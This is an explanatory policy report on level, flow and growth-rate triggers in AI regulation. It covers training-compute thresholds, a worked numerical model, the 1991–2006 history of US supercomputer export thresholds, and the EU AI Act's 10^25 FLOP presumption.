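# Stock and flow indicators in AI governance thresholds and triggers

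## Levels, flows and rates of change as regulatory triggers

Most rules on advanced AI apply only once some quantity passes a threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, the yearly revenue of the company that built it, or the number of people who use it. The quantity and its threshold together make a trigger. So far lawmakers have mostly used levels, meaning quantities as they stand on a given day. Some newer proposals instead use rates, such as how fast models improve over a year. The choice matters because algorithms become more efficient, so the same ability takes less computation each year, and because other developers keep reaching the point where the leader was a short while earlier. A threshold that picks out the right models one year can therefore pick out the wrong ones two years later, and thresholds on levels fail in different ways from thresholds on rates.

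### What a trigger does

Regulators cannot directly measure how dangerous a model is, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to rise with the risk. The most common proxy is the amount of computation used to train the model, or "training compute". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the reasoning for using it. Models with more training compute tend to have lower loss, which is the error in their predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk, because a misuser can do more with them and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a very crude proxy, since it is linked to risk only through these three loose correlations.

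Supporters of training compute thresholds defend them as a first filter despite their limitations. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer who reduces it will normally end up with a weaker model. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and a company that wants a low score can choose its tests accordingly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in big, power-hungry data centres. Sellers can also withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely.

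Because the proxy is crude, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Any more burdensome duties should depend on the test results. Other fields also work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does.

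Any such filter catches some models or firms that pose little risk (over-inclusion) and misses some that pose much (under-inclusion). California's frontier AI law of 2025, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses both errors in its findings. One finding says the law should track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Another acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

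### Levels, flows and the measures built on them

A *stock indicator*, or level, is a quantity at a point in time, such as the number of AI chips in a country. A *flow indicator* is a quantity per unit of time, such as the number of chips the country imports in a year. A *growth rate* is how fast a level or flow is changing. In AI, people usually give it as a yearly multiple.

AI chips illustrate all three. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the stock, the world's cumulative AI computing capacity, at more than 15 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The flow is the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, this flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The flow therefore kept rising while its growth rate fell by more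 than half. If a rule referred to "the growth of AI compute" without specifying which measure it meant, its results would differ greatly depending on the reading.

Units cause much of the confusion. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, while FLOP/s is the number it can perform each second. A law review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the compute used in a training run to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations a second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

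With that in hand, the awkward cases sort out as follows.

- **Training compute** builds up second by second, but the rules add it up over a whole run, which makes it a level. It belongs to a model, and it can only go up. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about what to add. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, since in 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, though such later enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.
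- **Installed compute** has a "per second" in its unit and so looks like a flow. It is a stock of machines. The FLOP/s rating describes what the machines could do at any moment, much as horsepower describes an engine that may be switched off.
- **Annual revenue** is a true flow, which California uses as a test of size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales falls outside the term, however large its models.
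- **Monthly active users** are a count over a rolling window. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, as *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains, platforms publish a monthly figure averaged over the past six months, and the line stands at 45 million. The result behaves like a level that arrives late. If a service grows 20 per cent a month, its six-month average is about a third below its latest count.

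An *increment trigger* fires when a level has risen by a set amount or multiple since the last check. For instance, a rule might require retesting a model whenever its compute has quadrupled. A *frontier-relative threshold* is set at a fraction of the leading model's value and changes as that value changes. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold at one-tenth the compute of the current highest-compute model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the capability a developer gets from each unit of computation, and *effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base date.

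The last term, *time to threshold*, is the time an actor would need, at its present capacity, to reach a set level. For example, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any cluster of linked machines able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

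But developers can train for much longer than that. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop making economic sense at about nine months. Over nine months at full speed, a cluster about one twenty-fourth as large would also get to 10^26. Its owner would have had to report the model but not the machines. (Real clusters run below their maximum, so the true multiple is smaller.)

Percentage growth rates need a scale with a meaningful zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score estimated from many benchmarks, and its frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. That is steady growth in points, but a smaller percentage of the score each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI systems speeding up AI research, defines capability as the exponential of the index, which makes a 14-point gain a more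 than millionfold increase. None of these measures is wrong, so a rule that fires when "capability grows by more than 20 per cent a year" is undefined until someone chooses the scale.

### Harms of level and harms of speed

The right indicator for a rule depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A rough test is to imagine the same capability arriving ten years later. The harm depends on the level of capability if it would be much the same after the delay, and on the speed of change if most of it would go away.

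The risk of misuse depends mostly on the level of AI capability. California's law includes among its catastrophic risks a model that gives expert-level help in creating a biological or chemical weapon, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The harm someone could do with such a model depends on how capable it is, and hardly at all on whether the field took one year or ten to build it.

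Other harms come from people and institutions failing to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points to labour markets, where an upheaval may do more harm the faster it happens, as some economists think was the case when Chinese imports hit American manufacturing towns. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) look at AI companies themselves and define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If AI systems do more of the research, the company has more code and experiments to review each week, each decision may lead to a bigger jump in capability, and the company may employ fewer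 people who could notice a mistake.

The size of these speed harms is much less certain than their existence. Chan and colleagues also note that the gap could shrink because AI agents leave detailed logs and AI tools can help with reviewing. Their paper lists things to measure because few of the measurements exist yet.

Concerns about levels and rates overlap, because a dangerous level is less dangerous if people have had more time to prepare for it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The firm cannot scale back down, and everyone learns about the technology both from scaling and from waiting. The firm either does not bear the full harm if the technology is bad or gets an outsized share of the gains if it is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who wants the best guaranteed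 result, whatever the firm privately learns, should impose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's growth in each period, which the regulator revises as information comes in. In an extension, waiting also gives society time to turn a bad technology into a good one, for example through safety research or vaccines, though this may get harder the further the technology has already scaled.

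The result is strong, but it does not make the case for growth-rate triggers. Their speed limit is formally a schedule of maximum levels, one for each date. A firm that has stayed far below the schedule may jump up to it in one step without penalty. The model also contains only one firm, with no rivals or followers. In practice, rivals are an immediate concern. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, except when keeping the promise would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead.

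### A model with numbers

Suppose the leading training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, leading runs grow 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The starting point is a round number that real runs have already passed. The rates are close to published ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010 and a yearly tripling of efficiency, and Epoch AI's latest figure for compute growth in frontier language models is fivefold a year since 2020.

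Effective compute grows by the product of the two rates, 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. After *t* years, the leader's effective compute is 10^26 × 13.5^*t*, and the compute needed to match today's leader has fallen to 10^26 ÷ 3^*t*.

| Years from now | Leader's training run (FLOP) | FLOP needed to match today's leader | Leader's effective compute (today = 1) | Line at one tenth of the leader (FLOP) |
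|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 13.5 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 182 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2,460 | 9.1 × 10^26 |

Suppose a regulator sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models at that scale can do something dangerous today. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of three each year, it reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). A developer could then have the dangerous capability with a tenth of the compute that triggers the rule. If efficiency instead doubles every nine months, an estimate the law review article cites, this takes 2.5 years. The price falls even faster. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys has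 grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Combined with the threefold annual fall in compute needs, that growth would cut the bill for the same capability from $70 million to about $3 million in 2.1 years.

A frontier-relative line set at one tenth of the leader's compute starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises 4.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to match today's leading capability falls threefold a year. The two cross after about ten and a half months, and from then on a new model as capable as today's leader falls below the line. This is a problem if the harm depends on the absolute level of capability, because the capability is as dangerous as before but the rule no longer covers it. If the regulator is worried about new and unfamiliar capabilities, this is roughly what it wants.

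Suppose a growth-rate trigger fires when a developer's largest training run grows more than tenfold in a year. The leading developer's largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, so the trigger never fires, even though the run is about 1,850 times as large after five years. If the same tenfold rule applies to effective compute, which grows 13.5-fold a year, it fires every year. Under steady exponential growth, a growth-rate trigger is either always off or always on, regardless of the level, so a regulator cannot use it to tell when a tool has become good enough for a misuser's purposes.

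A trigger on the growth rate of effective compute can detect a change of pace. Suppose AI systems take over much of the research and algorithmic efficiency starts to rise ninefold a year instead of threefold. If training compute is still growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute then grows 40.5-fold, and a trigger set at, say, 20-fold would fire. A trigger on the growth of raw training compute would not, because all of the acceleration is in the algorithms. However, Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation, since researchers have not agreed on which performance test to tie it to or when to run that test.

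Faster growth also widens the gap in effective compute between competitors. In the stipulated model, a developer six months behind the leader has about 3.7 times less effective compute. With 40.5-fold annual growth, the same six-month lag produces a 6.4-fold gap.

**An increment trigger** falls between a level trigger and a rate-of-change trigger, because it fires repeatedly as the level rises and more often when progress speeds up. A rule that requires new tests each time effective compute quadruples would fire about every 6.4 months in the steady case and every 4.5 months in the accelerated case. Applying the rule still requires measuring effective compute.

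A smaller developer whose training runs grow from 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP in one year has grown 20-fold, so it triggers the tenfold rule. The leader does not, although by the end of the year it is using 225 times as much compute, at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule also cannot be applied to a company's first model, which has no earlier figure to compare with. The obvious fix is to apply the growth test only above a floor of, say, 10^25 FLOP. But this would exclude small developers that are growing fast. One growing 20-fold a year would overtake the leader in under five years if it could keep going, and its growth rate would show this long before its compute level did.

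### Why the line is hard to move

Both Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act provided for updates to their thresholds, but it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower them. Lowering a fixed threshold threefold a year would hold it at a constant capability in the model above, but it would also bring in start-ups and university groups with far smaller budgets. Raising it would keep the number of regulated firms manageable but let more capable models escape regulation. Heim and Koessler call this a dilemma, and add that efficiency sets only the upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. It can stay the same or rise if defences improve or if models above it turn out to be harmless. Cheaper chips let more people afford a model trained with 10^26 operations, but they don't change what it can do.

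*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the year before. If the threshold instead covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. An agency with a fixed staff would find this relative threshold much easier to administer. But the count stays steady because older capabilities drop out of scope, which the model described above suggests happens in less than a year.

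Changing a training threshold also does not help with capability that comes from sources other than training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, repeats a list of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute when the model answers. The paper concludes that training thresholds are still useful as a pre-screen but do not govern what happens once a model is trained.

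California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A total such as training compute meets these criteria fairly well, but a growth rate does worse because it requires two comparable measurements a year apart, and the developer usually holds both.

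## American export controls on supercomputers, 1990s to 2006

Between 1991 and 2006, the United States used a single speed rating to decide which computers a company could sell abroad without special permission. Computers kept getting faster, so officials kept raising the threshold. With each increase, people argued again about whether the newly exempt machines still mattered to foreign weapons programmes.

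The rating was *composite theoretical performance*, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the hardware alone, mainly from how fast the processors could carry out each type of operation and the length of the numbers they handled. One MTOPS is roughly a million floating-point operations per second. The rating is a level indicator. It measured a single machine as shipped and did not reflect anything the buyer later did with it.

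### A threshold that rose a thousandfold

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense Departments, covers the early history. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control about ten of the fastest machines by name. In 1991 they replaced the names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. Within two years, makers of desktop workstations found themselves classed as supercomputer companies, and an employee of one of them, Silicon Graphics, challenged President Clinton about it during a visit. The administration proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but agreed on 1,500 in talks with Japan.

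In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes. (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- **Tier 2**, which took in much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, had two thresholds. Civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and buyers with links to the military or to weapons proliferation needed one from 2,000.
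- **Tier 4**, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy practically nothing.

The table tracks the tier 3 threshold, which caused most of the trouble. The first two rows cover the period before the tiers existed and give the rating at which the special supercomputer safeguards began.

| Date | Threshold | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
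| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Four tiers begin |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 civilian | After increases announced in July 1999 and February 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | One threshold for all tier 3 buyers |
| Between August 2000 and January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | Sixth revision since 1993 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Seventh revision |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

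The rise from 195 to 190,000 was nearly thousandfold but uneven. The civilian threshold did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half years.

### The floor and the ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method that anyone could repeat. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important security problem requires a fast computer, some country of concern has the skill to use one for it, and governments are able to control the machines.

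These conditions set a floor and a ceiling for any threshold. The floor is the performance of the best machine that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer, or of the best machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the lowest performance above the floor that a worrying application requires. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without keeping any computing capability from countries of concern, while a threshold above the ceiling leaves some machines capable of that application uncontrolled.

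To find the floor, the researchers looked at each type of machine's size and price, how many had been sold, how many dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed that a popular machine escapes control about two years after it goes on sale. This gave a floor of about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, which they expected to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. To find the ceiling, they asked people who ran military applications for the smallest machine that would do the job, and looked up its rating. A group of research and development uses, including sonar sensors and radar imaging, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including weather forecasting for military operations, began at about 10,000.

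The usable range in 1995 therefore ran from about 4,200 to 7,000. The government put its civilian threshold for tier 3 at the top of this range. Its military threshold of 2,000 was below the floor, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it. (A licence requirement may still be worth having below the floor if its purpose is to make someone look at the buyer.)

The lower bound is less precise than it looks. GAO criticized the study for giving no empirical evidence that machines at this level had become uncontrollable, and for not estimating what controlling them would cost. Sales could become too numerous to track at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues themselves called controllability partly subjective, and noted that some workstations might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two.

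### How the range narrowed

Ordinary chips did the most to raise the floor. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was at least twice the performance that had defined a supercomputer in 1994.

Buyers could also join many such machines into a cluster. The rule applied to individual machines, so each one could be well below the threshold and need no licence. By 1999, people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the President set the following year. A computer with four processor slots could also ship with one processor and get the other three later. In 1998, GAO asked the agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded exported machines in breach of the rules, and they had none. The AI chip export rules of 2025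 and 2026 have the same weakness of applying to single items, even though the total a buyer assembles is what matters.

How far clusters raised the floor depends on the application. Clusters do well on work that splits into independent pieces and badly on work whose parts must constantly exchange data. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build. The State Department later held that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively, while the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a stand-alone machine. Both could be right about different applications, in which case no single floor would exist.

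Foreign suppliers mattered less than the American industry's complaints might suggest. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market. Their competitors were three Japanese companies, one German and one British, all from countries with similar export controls. The computers that Russia, China and India had developed themselves were believed to have limited capabilities. Goodman and colleagues had also found that Western products set the floor for the control threshold. Other countries were catching up with the United States mainly because American parts had become cheap and easy to buy.

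Better software lowers the upper end of the range. The computing power needed for a fixed problem gradually falls as algorithms and models improve, and it does not go back up. The study's figures came from American users, who had plenty of hardware. It acknowledged that scientists in Russia or China might have written more efficient programs because they had less, which would put the true ceiling below the estimate.

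The study's forecast implies that the floor would rise by about 35 per cent a year. Starting from 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, it would take 2.9 years to reach the level of an application that needs 10,000 MTOPS. If better software also cut the application's needs by 20 per cent a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the two would meet after 1.7 years, at about 6,900 MTOPS. Lowering the threshold to follow the application would work only until that point, because computers below the floor cannot be effectively controlled.

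New applications keep appearing at the top of the range, so it need not close for good. But the old justifications had largely gone by 1995, when the study judged that the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode could no longer be controlled. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found controls still viable but much weaker. It was getting hard to find an application that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible to run without a controllable machine.

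### What Congress asked and what it was told

The 1996 changes cut computer export licences from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. They also left sellers to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which could be hard in China without information that only the US government had. Sellers sent machines to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

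The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence. The threshold served as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler propose for training compute. The act also required officials to check on the computers after delivery. These checks could confirm where a computer was but not what it was being used for. In China, where the government dictated the schedule, more than 700 checks were outstanding by January 2002.

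Congress also made it harder to raise the tier 3 threshold. At least 60 days before an increase, the President had to report to Congress on whether foreign countries could supply computers in the range to be released, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and what those uses would mean for national security. The reports dealt mostly with foreign supply, which corresponds to the floor in the 1995 study, and less with military uses and their effects, which correspond to the ceiling.

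The evidence for these thresholds was often an industry forecast. The August 2000 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS rested on an eight-processor machine, rated at 26,000, that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. The case for a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS rested on servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, which ten named companies were supposed to be producing by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. A market research firm had no record of anyone shipping such a server in the first quarter of 2002.

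The reports gave even less detail on military uses. The 1998 follow-up study had identified 172 military applications running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the President's August 2000 report mentioned 22. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase released to civilian buyers, though applications did not necessarily need machines as powerful as the ones they ran on. By 2002, computers at or below the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing requirements. Defense officials told GAO that this threshold was based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, rather than on military applications.

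GAO argued convincingly that the White House had not done the analysis the law required, but it is less clear that the analysis would have changed the threshold. If exports of a machine really cannot be controlled, a list of its military uses only describes capabilities that controls can no longer keep from other countries. The State Department took roughly this position, conceding gaps in the report but standing by the decision. However, the claim that exports could not be controlled was itself poorly supported, because it relied on servers that hardly anyone made.

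The United States had also changed its threshold alone. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated such controls, still used a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS.

### A new unit in 2006

By then few people defended the MTOPS rating. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that replaced it, explains why. The old formula counted the short operations that cheap chips perform for sound and video, which overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The government considered vector supercomputers far more useful for weapons work.

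The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only high-precision floating-point operations. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if it uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it does not, and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. With the threshold at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector machine above 2.5 trillion. The threefold difference between the weights roughly approximated how the two types compared across a range of applications.

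This was a better measure, since it put the burden on the machines that were more worrying and easier to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the choice of 0.75 partly by the Chinese clusters that had appeared on the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, but GAO could not work out from the agencies' records why they had picked this figure over the others they considered. In its review, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO concluded that the White House had again fallen short of what Congress required. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and under the new threshold 28 of them could go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions.

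The threshold still became outdated under the new unit. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, according to the rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in December 2015.

### The case for an automatic yearly increase

An alternative was to let the threshold rise automatically. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) proposed this before most of the disputes. The official threshold was then 100 million floating-point operations per second, and experts expected desktop computers to pass it that year, which would have raised the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The subpanel suggested controlling only the most powerful few per cent of computers, an approach similar to the frontier-relative thresholds now proposed for AI. It also proposed that controls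 on each product expire after a set time, perhaps two years for one costing $4,000 or less and ten for one costing $1 million or more, unless a government agency objected.

Sandia National Laboratory later proposed tying the threshold to chips in mass production and reviewing it every six months. Makers would have to show perhaps 100 or 500 actual domestic sales before they could export freely. Some experts preferred a threshold based on rank in the Top 500 list. An official objected that the sales-based version had no basis in national security interests.

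As a rough test against the record, suppose the civilian threshold for tier 3 had started at 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 and risen by a fixed percentage each year. The rate could have been 35 per cent, as implied by the 1995 forecast of the floor, or 73 per cent, which would have matched the actual figure for 2002 but which nobody could have known in advance.

| Date | Actual threshold (MTOPS) | Rising 35% a year | Rising 73% a year |
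|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| January 1999 | 7,000 | 17,000 | 36,000 |
| End of August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 88,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 42,000 | 190,000 |

The slower index does surprisingly well until 2000, when it matches the figure the President chose. By 2002 it reaches only 42,000, less than a quarter of the actual threshold of 190,000. The evidence for 190,000 was weak, so some of that gap may count in the index's favour, but 42,000 was also well below what clusters had reached by 1999. Sandia's version might have done better than either, because its sales test would have excluded a server that nobody had shipped.

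An index would have avoided much of the delay and error that came with manual updating. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense, and a letter from an industry coalition prompted the 2002 revision. In the 2006 rule, the government admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked an old figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the regulations when they raised the main threshold.

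A machine rated at 10,000 MTOPS illustrates the drawback of indexing. A 2001 National Nuclear Security Administration report, which GAO cites, concluded that computers rated at or above this level would be of significant use to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Under the actual rules, a civilian buyer in China needed a licence for such a machine until at least July 1999. The slower index would have removed this requirement in early 1997, and the faster one in the autumn of 1996. The machine could still have solved the same weapons problems after the requirement was removed.

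How much that matters depends on where the floor was. Under the 1995 forecast, machines of this power would have become uncontrollable around mid-1998, so the slower index would have lost about a year of useful control. If GAO was right that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions, the loss would have been greater. An index tied to the floor would release only machines that licensing could no longer control, but it would require measuring the floor every year, which is the contentious work an index is supposed to avoid.

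The purpose of the controls is also disputed. The aim in the President's 2006 report was to keep the United States ahead by controlling the most advanced systems. An index suits that aim well because a lead is relative, but it does not suit a policy of denying a particular capability. Defense officials pointed out that computers last three to six years and many of those exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer no longer useful to the American government may still have military value to a country of concern.

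The 1991 subpanel's right of objection offers a compromise, since the threshold would rise by default but an agency could keep controls on a machine that still mattered. Under the rule Congress imposed for fiscal 1998, by contrast, the President had to justify every increase. To use the right of objection well, however, an agency would have to know which military applications needed which machines. In 2006 the Defense Department called a comprehensive analysis of that kind impractical because the applications were too numerous and varied and computing was changing too fast.

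## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is fixed, like the old MTOPS limits on supercomputers, but most quantities in the field grow several-fold a year, so somebody has to decide when to move it and in which direction.

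### A fixed number and a moving definition

The presumption makes a vaguer legal test easier to apply. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its size, training data and number of users.

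Read literally, the test compares a model with the current frontier. A model that led the field in 2023 no longer matches the most advanced models, but its training compute will always be above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler conclude that the Commission should update the figure as the frontier moves, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the leading models of that date. The Commission seems to share this aim. In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it wrote that it may change the number or add further thresholds so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models".

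It would do this by a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that the Commission writes and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51(3) calls for one when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary "to reflect the state of the art". That wording doesn't settle whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track danger, while an advancing state of the art is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware rests on a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

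A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of that happening, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties apply in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models.

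The company can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties fall away. But a convincing rebuttal will usually have to wait until training is over. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer knows it will cross the threshold once it has committed its chips to the main training run, shortly before the run starts. No model exists to test at that point, so the developer could only point to similar models.

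The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The 10^25 figure appears to be unchanged at the end of 2026. EU lawmakers amended the Act that year, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. But the Commission's proposal for those amendments mainly concerned other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, and did not change the figure. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, made the most concrete suggestion for changing it, which was to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. The European Commission (2025) released their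 study that October as one of six by outside experts, none of which represents the Commission's official position.

### What goes into the total

A recital of the Act (explanatory text that helps courts interpret the law) says the total covers everything done to enhance a model before deployment. This includes the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that other AI models produce. The Commission kept this broad reading in its July 2025 guidelines.

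Erben and colleagues propose a somewhat narrower rule. They would count all computation that directly updates the parameters of the finished model, and exclude failed experiments and abandoned branches. They would exclude the computation used to generate most synthetic data, since a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it, but they acknowledge that the recital includes this computation. If a developer builds one model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they would count only the largest of the ten, so the parts contribute 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and that regulators would have to reconsider it if any did.

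Developers can estimate total training compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. Or they can multiply the number of active parameters in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When outsiders must guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so people can disagree about whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

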